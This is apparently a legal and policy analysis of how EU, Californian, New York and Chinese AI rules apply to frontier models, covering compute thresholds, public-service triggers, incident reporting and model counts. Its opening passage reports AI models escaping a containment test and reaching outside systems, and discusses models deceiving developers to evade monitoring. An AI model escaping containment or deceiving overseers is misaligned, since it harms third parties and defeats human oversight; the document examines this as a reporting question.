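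The Commission could also argue that a test that reaches real companies' systems is testing in real-world conditions, which the exclusion in Article 2(8) does not cover. The companies running the test would answer that they had planned a simulation. Their argument may be stronger, because the Act defines such testing as taking place outside a laboratory or simulation to gather data about a system, which describes a planned trial better than an escape. But if the exclusion covers every test that a company meant to contain, it gives the most protection to companies whose containment fails, which seems to fit poorly with the Act's aims.

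An earlier case suggests that the Commission thinks the Act applies to at least some incidents during testing. In May, OpenAI models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a repository of software packages. According to Soares, the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI did not submit a report that the Act required.

OpenAI and Anthropic have also signed the EU's voluntary Code of Practice, which commits them to reassess risks after serious incidents and report cyber incidents. This gives the Commission a more specific standard to hold them to. The Code does not settle the dispute over scope, because it describes how to meet the Act's duties and cannot extend them to models the Act excludes.

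California's SB 53 gives almost the reverse result. It was in force throughout the summer and covers a large frontier developer's models during testing if they were trained with more than 10^26 operations, but the breaches may not have been reportable. A loss of control is a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, and none of these accounts describes either. Harm from a catastrophic risk also qualifies, but the threshold is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

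The remaining possibility is a model that deceives its developer to evade controls or monitoring. This counts only if it happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. An agent that hid its actions during an ordinary hacking test might qualify, since the company designed the test to measure hacking rather than deception. An agent that openly broke into another company's systems but injured nobody probably would not qualify.

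## China's trigger: generative services offered to the public

The Interim Measures, China's main regulation on generative AI, apply only to services offered to the public, so a company in mainland China can test an unreleased model of any size without coming under them. The company may still have duties under other rules, because China has kept adding AI regulations since 2023. Officials also deal with the leading companies informally.

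### The four tests

Article 22 defines generative AI technology as models and related technologies that can generate content such as text, images, audio or video. The definition sets no minimum size and does not require a model to be general-purpose. It includes a small model that only draws logos, which would be neither a foundation model in California nor a general-purpose AI model in the EU. It excludes a model that only ranks search results, because that model generates no content, but an older regulation on recommendation algorithms covers it. Someone also has to use the model to provide a service, so a finished but unused model does not meet this first test.

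The service must also be offered to the public. Article 2 covers the use of generative AI "to provide services to the public" in mainland China, in the translation on AGORA, but the Measures do not define "the public". A chatbot that anyone can sign up for clearly qualifies, whether free or paid, but one open only to 2,000 invited testers might not. Lawyers at Covington & Burling expected regulators to decide such questions case by case (Luo, Dan and Ponder (2023), in *Key Takeaways from China’s Finalized Generative Artificial Intelligence Measures*).

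The third test is whether that public is in mainland China, so the Measures can cover a foreign company that has no office there. Under Article 20, the national internet regulator tells other state bodies to take "technical measures and other necessary measures" against foreign services that break Chinese rules. In *Interim Measures of Generative AI Services Released*, a commentary from the law firm Han Kun, Duan, Cai and Jin (2023) expect this to mean blocking websites and apps. Luo and colleagues point out that the article gives regulators no authority to audit the foreign provider. A Californian company that does not want Chinese users therefore risks little by ignoring the Measures.

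A provider whose service meets these three tests has general duties, such as taking responsibility for content and running a complaints system. Under the fourth test, in Article 17, it must also carry out a security assessment and file details of its algorithms if the service has "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization", another phrase the Measures leave undefined. Luo and colleagues infer from other Chinese regulations that the phrase could cover services that let people express opinions publicly or can mobilise them for specific activities, such as forums, chat rooms and short-video accounts. An app that only sharpens photographs might not be covered, but a general chatbot would be hard to exclude because it can write political arguments for any user.

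### Why the final text is narrower than the draft

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, published a stricter draft on 11 April 2023 and took comments for about a month. Seven agencies issued the final version on 13 July. It added a clause excluding organisations that research, develop or use generative AI without offering it to the mainland public, as *China's new regulation over Generative AI is less stringent than previously known* (Jia and Wang, 2023) noted that day. The draft had required every provider to complete the security assessment and algorithm filing before serving the public. The final version limits these steps to services that meet the public-opinion test and no longer expressly requires them before launch.

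Other changes lightened the remaining duties. The agencies dropped a three-month deadline for retraining a model to stop it from producing the same illegal content again. The duty to ensure that training data was accurate became a duty to take effective measures to improve its accuracy.

Duan and colleagues attribute the exclusion to public comments. Without it, developers would have had to comply while still building their models, and many companies worried about duties for tools that only their own staff would use. Industrial policy mattered too. The CAC wrote the draft alone but issued the final text with the ministries responsible for science, industry and economic planning. The final text cites the law on scientific and technological progress as one of its legal bases. The United States was restricting China's access to advanced chips at the time, and the legal scholar Liming Wang argued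 that China's greatest danger was falling behind technologically.

The exclusion is therefore a deliberate gap, like California's exemption for models behind the frontier. But the agencies were weighing the burden of content controls. Neither the Han Kun lawyers nor Jia and Wang mention that a model could be dangerous before anyone outside the company had used it.

### Five cases

| Case | What the text settles | What depends on the regulator |
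|---|---|---|
| Research | Outside the Measures while nobody offers the model to the public | Whether a demonstration for selected outsiders is a public service |
| Use inside a company | Outside | Whether "inside" includes contractors or franchisees |
| Access sold only to businesses | A customer that builds a public service on the model is a provider | Whether the supplier is one too, and whether business customers can be "the public" |
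| Open-weight release | Anyone who runs the model as a public service is a provider | Whether publishing the parameters is itself a service |
| Service offered only abroad | Outside | Whether mainland users who find a way in change the answer |

The exclusion for research and internal use has no limit on compute or capability. A company could train a model with 10^27 operations, ten times the American threshold, and have 50,000 employees use it without becoming a provider. It would become one if it opened the model to its customers. An advertising agency that uses a model to write slogans is probably excluded too, because the public sees the slogans but does not receive a service that generates text. The line is clearer than the EU's, where internal use can count if it is essential to a service for others.

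**Access sold only to businesses** is harder to classify. Under Article 22, a company is a provider even if it offers its generative AI service through "programmable interfaces and other means", so a developer cannot avoid the Measures merely by selling API access instead of running its own chatbot. But Article 2 uses "generative AI services" to mean services to the public, so the Measures do not cover every API.

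Suppose a developer sells API access to a law firm, whose staff use it to draft contracts, and to a travel company, which builds it into a public app. The law firm is an internal user and the travel company is a provider. Luo and colleagues think the developer could also be a provider, since the Chinese public uses its technology through the travel app. If the law firm were the only customer, the developer's status would depend on how the regulator interprets "the public". An API that any company can buy online looks more like a public offer than a contract negotiated with one firm does.

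An older regulation makes this question less important. The Deep Synthesis Provisions, in force since January 2023, cover generated text, images and voices, and they apply to both the company that runs a service and its technical supporters. According to Han Kun's overview of Chinese AI rules, *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (解, 任 and 周, 2026), both have to file their algorithms if the service meets the public-opinion test. The developer behind the travel app would probably have to file under these provisions alone. The travel company could not avoid its own duties by switching to a foreign model. Duan and colleagues explain that a domestic company that builds a foreign service into a public product has to comply with the Measures and can be punished if it does not.

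The Measures do not mention **open-weight release**. Publishing a model's parameters is probably not a service in itself, because the developer supplies only the model and the people who download it do the generating. But Article 22 also covers providing a service by "other means", and the CAC does not require the computing to take place on the provider's machines. The filings it completed in September and October 2026 include three services that run on users' phones. These filings offer only limited guidance on open-weight release, because a company usually maintains such a phone feature, while a model's publisher may have no further contact with its users. The question matters most for a laboratory that only publishes models. DeepSeek is a provider in either case because it also runs a public chatbot.

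The Measures clearly do not cover a **service offered only abroad**. A Chinese company that offers an app only in Brazil has no duties under them for that app, but export rules might apply. In October 2026 the government proposed controls on 23 AI-related technologies, including large language models, according to *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026), an article on ChinaTechNews.com. An account affiliated with China's state broadcaster said the controls would not cover access from abroad through APIs, websites and mobile apps, but that transferring the model itself or deploying it on servers overseas would come under closer oversight. The Brazilian app would then be unaffected if it ran from Shanghai, but the company might need clearance to copy the model to a data centre in São Paulo. Open-weight releases raise the same issue, since people anywhere can download a published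 model.

### Filing in practice

Article 17 refers only to the algorithm filing that the 2022 regulation on recommendation algorithms created. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) has since built a separate procedure for generative AI. Its latest notice of completed filings, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), describes two routes. Providers of generative services file with the national office. A company registers with a local office instead if its app directly calls a model that has already been filed. Apps already online must display the name of the model they use and its filing or registration number.

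The two routes give developers a commercial reason to file even where the text leaves their duty unclear. The travel company can register locally if its supplier's model is on the national list. Otherwise it would presumably have to go through a full filing itself, and might well choose another supplier.

| Period | New national filings | New local registrations | Totals at the end of the period |
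|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 446 | 330 | 748 filed, 435 registered |
| January to October 2026 | 497 | 520 | 1,245 filed, 955 registered |

MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) gives the figures for 2025, and the second row comes from the CAC's totals for the end of October 2026. Filings rose from about 37 a month to 50, and registrations from about 28 to 52. Much of the growth therefore comes from new apps that use models already on the list.

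Providers have filed well over a thousand services under the Chinese trigger, so it covers far more products than the American laws, which apply to only a handful of companies. The number of filings also suggests that the CAC reads the public-opinion test broadly, since these services are unlikely to all be forums or anything like them.

A filing in Chinese law is formally a record, not a permit, but in practice the difference may be small. Under Article 21, regulators can order a provider that violates the Measures to correct the problem, and can suspend the service if the provider refuses or the case is serious. A company that has spent heavily on a public chatbot is therefore unlikely to launch it without completing the filing. Compliance Week's *China's "Mythos moment" is coming. Its release gate is already built* (2026) argued that China already has a way to control the release of very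 powerful models.

However, the Chinese procedure was designed mainly to control content. The Measures require a security assessment because a service could influence opinion, and a model that could help plan a cyberattack goes through the same procedure as one that writes poems. The national standard for these services, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), sets basic safety requirements and took effect in November 2025. Like the Measures, it applies to generative AI services, so it does not extend the rules to models that are not offered to the public. Article 16 of the Measures tells agencies to write rules "by type and grade", which gives them a basis for treating more capable models differently.

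### What the 2025 and 2026 rules added

| Rule | Status | Trigger | Effect on a model with no public release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling measures | In force since September 2025 | Providing a service that generates content, or distributing such content on a platform | Little or none |
| Amended Cybersecurity Law | In force since January 2026 | Its AI article gives tasks to the state | No new duty specific to AI |
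| AI ethics review measures | In force since March 2026 | AI research or development in China that may pose ethical risks | Ethics review |
| Measures on human-like AI companions | In force since July 2026 | Offering the mainland public continuing emotional interaction with an AI | None |
| Export controls on AI technologies | Proposed in October 2026 | Transferring listed technologies abroad | Possible control if the model leaves China |

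*人工智能月刊* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm Merits & Tree, describes the amended Cybersecurity Law as a foundation for AI governance, which is a fair description of the law's political importance. The law's article on AI commits the state to support research and computing infrastructure, improve ethical rules, and strengthen risk monitoring and security supervision. Agencies can cite the article when they write new regulations, but it imposes no obligations on developers.

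The measures on companion services contain the only numerical trigger among the rules in Han Kun's overview. A provider needs a security assessment when it launches a companion service or changes it significantly, and again when the service reaches 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. These thresholds reflect how many people a service could affect, so a companion app built on a small model can exceed them while a much stronger model used only by engineers may not. None of the rules in the overview has a compute threshold.

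The ethics measures, which Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* translates in full, do cover AI research and technological development in China if it may pose ethical risks to, for example, human dignity, public order, or life and health. The person in charge of a project applies to the organisation's own ethics committee, or to an outside service centre if it has no suitable committee. The application describes the algorithms, data sources, expected uses and emergency plan. The committee has 30 days to approve the project, require changes or reject it. Among other things, it must consider whether users can control the system and whether the system stays reliable in extreme situations. It reviews approved projects again, generally at least once a year, and can suspend or end them.

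China's general rules on ethics review, *科技伦理审查办法（试行）* (2023), already required organisations working on AI to set up a committee if their research involved ethically sensitive fields. The 2026 measures spell out the procedure for AI.

Three kinds of project also need a second review by experts the authorities organise: systems that combine humans and machines and strongly affect behaviour or health; highly autonomous decision-making systems for situations with safety risks; and models or applications capable of influencing public opinion, social mobilisation or social consciousness. The last item closely resembles the test in Article 17 of the Interim Measures, but it applies to developing a model, even without a public service. If regulators treat an ordinary public chatbot as able to influence opinion, it would be hard to argue that a stronger unreleased language model lacks that capability.

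The measures may lead to more expert review of unreleased models than of released ones. Under Article 26, a project may not need the second review if it already goes through filing or a similar procedure that includes ethical requirements. A company preparing a public chatbot might qualify for this waiver, but one building the same model for internal research has no such filing to rely on.

China therefore has a duty that depends on a model's ability to influence opinion, not on how much compute went into the model. A model that was exceptionally good at finding software vulnerabilities would need the second review only if it also fitted one of the listed descriptions.

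### Compute in the proposals for a national law

China still had no national law devoted to AI in early November 2026, according to Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026). On 3 November, an official of the state planning agency said the government would speed up work on a comprehensive AI law. The official also promised further legislation on data, computing power and algorithms, as well as safety standards covering the whole life of an AI system. The announcement did not include a compute threshold.

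A draft AI law that a group of Chinese scholars published in 2024 would have created a category of "critical AI" with special duties. A model could enter it by reaching an unspecified level of compute, parameters or scale of use. An earlier proposal from the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, available in English as DigiChina's *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0 (Expert Suggestion Draft)* (2023), would instead have required permits for a list of risky AI activities. Neither draft has legal force.

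Of the three criteria in the 2024 draft, only the scale of use can't be measured until a model is released. The parameter count is the crudest, because mixture-of-experts models use only some of their parameters for each token. Using all three would cover a small model that becomes very popular as well as a large one with few users. But a compute threshold would cover internal models only if the new law also dropped the public-service requirement. Otherwise, the threshold would only determine which public services face heavier obligations.

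### Whether powerful unreleased models escape

A developer in China that keeps its model from the public could plausibly escape binding duties, since the main regulation expressly excludes it and no other rule mentions compute. It is also plausible that ethics review, general laws and informal supervision still apply to it.

Developers of a model that is not offered to the public still have binding duties. The ethics measures apply to the model's development and use mandatory language. CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services*, a translation of the earlier draft, summarises the rule as requiring organisations that create AI models to set up ethics committees or outsource the review. China's laws on data security and personal information also apply to training data, whether or not the developer releases the model.

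The narrower claim that an unreleased model escapes duties designed for catastrophic risk is easier to defend. No Chinese rule described here requires a developer to tell the state that it has started a very large training run, or to test the model for dangerous capabilities in cybersecurity or biology. The developer's own committee usually does the first ethics review, and its members may hesitate to stop their employer's most important project. Ordinary internal use may also fall outside the ethics measures, because the measures cover research and development. Using a model to manage warehouses, for example, probably wouldn't count as research, though using it to design the next model would.

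The Chinese rules are stricter than California's SB 53 in that an ethics committee can reject a project before it begins, a power nobody has under SB 53. But they are weaker on public disclosure. SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to publish a safety framework and send the state summaries of the risks from internal use. Chinese organisations register their committees and listed projects with a state platform and file annual reports, but the measures do not require them to publish any of this, so outsiders have little way to tell how strict the reviews are.

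The evidence for informal supervision is also limited, though it shows that officials can act without a legal trigger. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026) reported in July, citing unnamed sources, that Alibaba, ByteDance and the start-up Z.ai had attended talks with the authorities about new export limits and tougher penalties for stealing AI technology. In October, the developers DeepSeek and MiniMax completed a registration process for releasing models openly and licensing them overseas, while the new export controls were still a proposal.

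These contacts give a Chinese company less reason to arrange its business around the wording of the Interim Measures. A company that keeps a model internal avoids the filing, but officials still supervise it, and it cannot predict what they will ask for. This supervision protects everyone else less than a written duty would. The reported talks were about keeping valuable technology in China, and they do not show that anyone examined what the companies' unreleased models could do.

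Shen (2026), in *China’s AI rise is powered by open-weight models*, reported analysts' warnings that officials might soon tighten the rules for the strongest models as Chinese models caught up with the frontier. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, concluded that the government had not yet decided how to balance open-source development with keeping AI secure and controllable, noting that President Xi Jinping had called for both in the same speech. Both articles are about open-weight models. Stricter rules on open-weight releases would not affect models that developers never release, and could give some developers another reason to keep their best models in-house.

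## How six kinds of developer fare under all the rules

Which rules apply to a developer depends on how much compute it used, how much it earns and whom it serves, and each jurisdiction combines these facts differently. The table shows how every trigger applies to six hypothetical developers, assuming that New York's law is already in force and that none of them has affiliates. Except where noted, each offers its model in the EU, California and New York but not to the public in mainland China. The large US company uses its model only for research in California and shares none of the output with Europe. The Chinese lab without a public service sells only to mainland companies, whose own staff use the model.

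| Developer | Main duties that apply | Main duties missed | Deciding fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| European firm, 3 × 10^25 model, $200 million revenue | EU: all systemic-risk duties | All American duties | Compute between 10^25 and 10^26 |
| US start-up, 2 × 10^26 model, $20 million revenue | EU: all systemic-risk duties. US: release report and incident reports | US: safety framework, risk summaries, fines | Revenue below $500 million |
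| Large US company, 5 × 10^26 model, internal use only | California: safety framework, incident reports, summaries of risks from internal use | EU: probably all duties. US: release report | No release |
| Chinese lab, 2 × 10^25 open-weight model, public chatbot at home | EU: all systemic-risk duties. China: content duties, security assessment, filing | All American duties | Compute between 10^25 and 10^26; public access in both Europe and China |
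| Chinese lab, 2 × 10^26 model, $300 million revenue, business customers only | China: ethics review | EU: all duties. US: all duties in practice. China: public-service duties | No public service and no foreign customers |
| Any developer, highly capable 8 × 10^24 model | EU: documentation, copyright policy, training summary | EU: systemic-risk duties. All American duties | Compute below 10^25 |

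### Two models between the lines

The European firm has every systemic-risk duty in the EU, from notification to cybersecurity. It can sell the same model in California without having to publish anything under SB 53 or report an accident there. Its revenue makes no difference in either place, because the EU has no revenue test for these duties and the American test applies only above 10^26 operations. At Clark's 2024 prices, the training run would have cost about $21 million, a tenth of the firm's annual revenue.

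The French developer Mistral is the closest real example. Clark guessed in 2024 that its Mistral Large model had cost more than $10 million to train. Epoch AI has since estimated that training took 1.1 × 10^25 operations for that model and 2.1 × 10^25 for Mistral Large 2. According to the law firm Quinn Emanuel, a provider that contests its classification can argue that the model lacks high-impact capabilities, or that it has them but presents no systemic risk. The first argument should get easier to make as the model falls further behind the frontier.

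The Chinese lab with the public chatbot has duties in both China and Europe. In China, it has the general duties of a provider and almost certainly must also complete the security assessment and algorithm filing. In Europe, offering the model for download is enough to place it on the market if the release is commercial.

Releasing a model's weights does not exempt a lab from the EU's systemic-risk duties. The lab has to notify the Commission, appoint a representative in the EU and evaluate the model, just as if it sold access through an API. Some of the duties achieve less for an open model. Guarding the parameters against theft does little once anyone can copy them, and the lab cannot recall a dangerous model from people who have already downloaded it, so testing before release matters more.

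Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) announced a model that resembles this case. The Chinese company offered K3 on its public website and through an API, and promised to release the parameters by 27 July 2026. The announcement listed 2.8 trillion total parameters and left further training details to a technical report. If K3 activated the same share of its parameters as DeepSeek's V4-Pro, about 3%, and trained on as much data, its pre-training would have taken about 1.7 × 10^25 operations. A sparser design would have taken fewer, reaching the European threshold of 10^25 operations at just under 2% active parameters.

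### Three models above both lines

The US start-up has far more duties in Europe than at home. If it offers its model to European customers, it takes on all the systemic-risk duties despite having only $20 million in revenue. In California and New York it has only the lighter duties, which carry no fines, and its revenue would have to grow 25-fold before the heavier ones applied. The training run alone would have cost about $140 million at Clark's prices, seven times the start-up's revenue.

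If the start-up stayed out of Europe, it would have only the lighter American duties. None of these laws would require it to assess whether its model could cause a catastrophe, even though the model's compute would be twice the American threshold.

The large US company has all of California's heavier duties except the release report. EU law probably requires nothing for this model unless the company puts it on sale in the EU, though the company would still have duties for any other models it sells there. The model took about as much computation to train as xAI's Grok 4, whose training run Epoch AI lists as the largest known, at roughly 5 × 10^26 operations.

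The Chinese lab with only business customers has the most room for regulatory arbitrage of the six. China's Interim Measures probably do not cover it, which leaves ethics review as its main duty at home. SB 53 is unlikely to apply to a company that does no business in California.

The lab's room for arbitrage depends heavily on which customers it chooses. A single contract with a German manufacturer would place the model on the EU market and trigger all the systemic-risk duties, because the Act treats sales to businesses and consumers alike. A Californian customer would probably make the lighter American duties enforceable, at least in principle, but the heavier ones would still not apply at $300 million in revenue. If a customer at home built a public app on the model, the lab would probably have to file an algorithm.

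No Chinese model with a published estimate comes close to 2 × 10^26 operations. The highest figure for a Chinese model on Epoch AI's list of large models is 3.6 × 10^25, for GLM-4-Plus from Zhipu, now called Z.ai. Epoch AI's estimate for Alibaba's later Qwen3-Max is 1.5 × 10^25. Both figures are rough, and a developer that has published nothing about its training may have trained a larger model.

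### A capable model below both lines

The developer of the 8 × 10^24 model has only the ordinary European duties, or fewer if the model is open source, and no American ones. The model's abilities would matter only if the Commission designated it as a systemic-risk model.

DeepSeek may have built almost exactly this model. According to its technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active for each token, and trained on 33 trillion tokens. The standard formula gives:

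6 × (4.9 × 10^10) × (3.3 × 10^13) ≈ 9.7 × 10^24 operations

This is 3% below the European line, and it covers only pre-training. The formula also omits attention computation, which may matter more than usual for a model trained on texts of up to a million tokens. If the later stages took 20% of all compute, the share Erben and colleagues estimated for DeepSeek's R1, the total would be 1.2 × 10^25 and the Commission would presume systemic risk. V4-Pro's status in Europe therefore probably depends on how much reinforcement learning and other later training DeepSeek did. In California, the model would be far below the threshold either way.

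Other strong Chinese models are more clearly below 10^25. The smaller V4-Flash, with 13 billion active parameters and trained on 32 trillion tokens, comes to about 2.5 × 10^24. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2* (2025) describes a model with 32 billion active parameters trained on 15.5 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.0 × 10^24.

### How many real models lie between the lines

Epoch AI's itemised list of models trained with at least 10^25 operations, dated June 2025, has 33 entries. Epoch AI estimated 23 of them at between 10^25 and 10^26 operations and two above 10^26, xAI's Grok-3 at 4.6 × 10^26 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 at 1.5 × 10^26. It gave no figure for the other eight, all from OpenAI or Google, but included them because their performance and their developers' hardware suggested at least 10^25 operations.

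Of the 12 developers on the list, seven are American, three are Chinese (ByteDance, Huawei and Zhipu), and the other two are Mistral and the Saudi oil company Aramco. Only xAI and Anthropic had a model estimated above 10^26, though some of the OpenAI and Google models without estimates may also exceed that threshold.

Epoch AI had already found more than 30 models above the European threshold by June 2025. Tech Jack Solutions' *Epoch AI May 2026* (2026) was therefore wrong to report that the number had risen from 12 to more than 30 in under two weeks in May 2026. The 12 may be a count of developers rather than models, since Epoch AI's list has 12 developers.

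Epoch AI's later tables add a few large models. Its comparison of open and closed models, which runs to May 2026, lists Grok 4 at about 5.0 × 10^26 operations, OpenAI's GPT-5 at 6.6 × 10^25 and Qwen3-Max at 1.5 × 10^25, but no longer gives a figure for Claude Opus 4. Its comparison of American and Chinese models lowers the figure for Grok-3 to 3.5 × 10^26. Grok-3 and Grok 4, both from xAI, are therefore the clearest known cases above the American threshold.

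The real number is almost certainly higher, because the May 2026 table has no compute figure for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, all of which score well above Grok 4. The count above 10^25 is also out of date. Developers announced about two such models a month during 2024, according to Epoch AI. At that rate the total would have reached about 70 by December 2026, though this extrapolates from an old trend. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, wrote in April that tens of models were likely to pass the European threshold in the coming months.

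Many of the individual estimates are too rough to show whether a model is above or below a threshold. Epoch AI labels its figures "confident" if they should be right within a factor of 3, "likely" within a factor of 10 and "speculative" within a factor of 30. GPT-5's figure is speculative, so its true total could be anywhere from 2.2 × 10^24 to 2.0 × 10^27, a range that includes both thresholds. That range is too wide to contradict the analysts whom Singer and Phillips-Robins cited in 2025, who placed recent OpenAI models above 10^26.

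When a developer publishes too little for a direct calculation, Epoch AI often estimates a model's training compute from its test scores. It checked this method on models whose compute it knew and found that the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B, the method gave 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP when the true figure was 7.9 × 10^24, which would have wrongly put the model above the European threshold of 10^25. Epoch AI also named 22 models that it thought were below the threshold but could not confidently rule out.

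None of these counts equals the number of models the laws cover. All 33 models on the list predate August 2025, when the European duties began, and three generate video, so they may not count as general-purpose. Epoch AI also leaves out unannounced models, so it would miss the large US company's internal model.

### Forecasts to the end of 2028

In April 2025, Kumar and Manning's *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecast a median of 165 released models above 10^25 FLOP and 81 above 10^26 FLOP by the end of 2028. The table shows these figures beside Epoch AI's count and projections.

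| Source | Date | Above 10^25 | Above 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, count | June 2025 | 33 | 2, with 8 more models of unknown size |
| Epoch AI, projection | Start of 2027 | Not given | About 30 (scenarios from 10 to 80) |
| Kumar and Manning, forecast | End of 2028 | 165 (90% interval 103 to 306) | 81 (90% interval 45 to 148) |
| Epoch AI, projection | Start of 2030 | Not given | 235 (scenarios from 61 to 528) |

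Kumar and Manning started from the total compute available for AI and worked down to individual models. They assumed that this total would grow about 4.1-fold a year, a weighted average of 3.4-fold, from a detailed analysis of chip supply, and 6.3-fold, from the historical record. They gave the lower estimate three times as much weight, a choice they called subjective.

They then assigned 40% of the compute to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. The rest would go to research experiments and running models for users. Finally, they divided the training compute among models of different sizes in the same proportions as in 2017 to 2023. Most training compute goes to the largest models. In 2023, models within a factor of ten of the largest used about 90% of it.

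The forecast could be too low or too high. It relies on Epoch AI's database of notable models, which misses some less prominent ones, so Kumar and Manning treat their medians as closer to a lower bound. They also leave out heavily modified versions of other companies' models, although the EU may count the modifier as a new provider. The forecast could be too high because some of the models will never be released outside China, some will not be general-purpose, and strict rules may discourage developers from releasing others. Reaching 165 by the end of 2028 would take about three new models a month from June 2025, one and a half times the 2024 rate.

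Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) used a different method and projected somewhat faster growth above 10^26. Epoch AI expected the largest training run to grow 4.6-fold a year and estimated how many other models would come close to it in size. If the projected number of models above 10^26 rises at a steady rate between 2027 and 2030, it will be about 120 at the end of 2028, well inside Kumar and Manning's interval. The low scenario assumes that spending on the largest computing cluster levels off at about $30 billion, and the high scenario assumes that it reaches $1 trillion by 2030. Epoch AI counts a base model and everything later trained from it as one model, so DeepSeek's V3 and R1 appear once.

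Nobody can yet tell how accurate the projection of 30 models by the start of 2027 is. Far fewer models have a published training compute estimate above 10^26, but that may only be because the leading developers disclose so little.

In June 2025, only two of the 25 models estimated to be above the European threshold of 10^25 were also above the American one, or 8%. At Kumar and Manning's medians, that share would rise to about half by the end of 2028, so California would cover a much larger proportion of these models. But the number of models between the two thresholds, which only the Commission regulates, would also grow, from 23 to roughly 84.

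Both forecasts use fixed thresholds. Kumar and Manning also tried a moving threshold, set at a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run so far, and found that it would cover a median of 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028. The other counts therefore grow rapidly mainly because the largest training runs keep growing while the thresholds stay fixed.

### Growing compute and growing efficiency

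Training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI. A developer that keeps up with this pace moves from 10^25 to 10^26 in about 17 months. The European firm with the 3 × 10^25 model would get there in nine. In practice the field's leaders took a little longer, 23 months, from GPT-4 in March 2023 to Grok-3 in February 2025. A leading developer is therefore under the European rules alone only temporarily, until it reaches the higher threshold and the American rules apply too.

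A developer's newer models do not always use more compute. Transformer, a publication about AI, reported that GPT-5 used less compute for pre-training than its predecessor. Had OpenAI kept making each GPT model about a hundred times larger than the last, GPT-5 would have needed around 10^27 operations. Epoch AI roughly estimates that it used less than a tenth of that, which would put OpenAI's flagship of August 2025 below the American threshold.

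Efficiency gains have the opposite effect on the gap, because they let developers build strong models without reaching either line. The next table uses Epoch AI's figures from May 2026 to compare compute with scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale. Eight points is roughly the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

| Model | Released | Training compute | Quality of estimate | Position | Score |
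|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | Likely | Between the lines | 126 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 | Speculative | Above both | 147 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 | Speculative | Between the lines | 150 |
| Qwen3-Max | September 2025 | 1.5 × 10^25 | Speculative | Between the lines | 145 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10^24 | Likely | Below both | 146 |
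| GLM-4.7 | December 2025 | 4.4 × 10^24 | Likely | Below both | 145 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10^24 | Likely | Below both | 148 |

Six of these models score within about five points of each other, although their estimated compute differs by a factor of more than 100. Kimi K2.5 matches Grok 4's score with about a ninetieth of the compute. DeepSeek-V3.2 scores 20 points higher than GPT-4 with a fifth of the compute, but of the two, the Commission would presume systemic risk only for GPT-4.

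The comparison with Grok 4 exaggerates the effect. Grok 4's compute figure could be wrong by a factor of 30, and Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) suggests that Grok 3 and Grok 4 were probably inefficient for their size. Kimi K2.5 also came out six months after Grok 4. DeepSeek's R1 and OpenAI's o1 may be a fairer pair, since R1 scored close behind o1 on some tests. Epoch AI puts R1 at 4 × 10^24 operations and guesses 4 × 10^25 for o1, a tenfold difference that happens to put the two models on opposite sides of the European threshold.

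Developers with little compute can close part of this gap through distillation. *Keeping up with the GPTs* reports that about 4 billion tokens can be enough to distil R1 into a smaller model. Training a 32-billion-parameter model on that much text takes less than 10^21 operations, which adds almost nothing to either legal total. One distilled model of that size scored 62% on GPQA, a difficult science test, compared with 72% for R1, but one with 1.5 billion parameters scored only 34%. Distilled models may also do better on the tests their developers targeted than on other work.

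For these reasons, Epoch AI doubts that efficiency and distillation can fully make up for having a tenth of the leaders' compute. The strongest model at any time will therefore probably be above both lines. This offers some reassurance to a legislature that cares only about the world's most capable model, but less if the danger lies in a fixed level of ability, such as being able to help someone make a weapon, because cheaper models also reach that level, only later. The delay can be short. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have been about four months behind the best closed ones on Epoch AI's index.

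European Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier told the law firm Pinsent Masons that many models were probably above the threshold, and that DeepSeek had shown developers could reach frontier capabilities with less compute.

Efficient developers are also using more compute each year, and some will soon pass the EU's 10^25 threshold. DeepSeek's V3 took about 3.4 × 10^24 operations in December 2024, and V4-Pro took almost three times as much about a year and a half later. Another increase of that size would put DeepSeek's next flagship at nearly 3 × 10^25, where the Commission would presume systemic risk without having to designate the model. At the same pace, DeepSeek would need more than three years from V4-Pro to reach 10^26. An efficient follower could spend most of that time between the two thresholds, with a model that only the EU's compute trigger covers, while a leading developer moves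 from one threshold to the other in a year and a half or two.

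## Whether developers change their behaviour to stay below a threshold

A developer gains from staying below a threshold only if complying with the duties above it would cost more than giving up the extra compute, sales or users. The laws specify the penalties, but both of these costs have to be estimated.

### What the duties and penalties cost

California can fine large frontier developers up to $1 million per violation for failing to publish or send a required document, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation* (2025). A company that skipped its safety framework, three release reports and four quarterly summaries in one year would risk about $8 million in fines. In New York, the maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, so the same eight omissions would risk $22 million. New York can also charge $1,000 a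 day for a missing ownership disclosure, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

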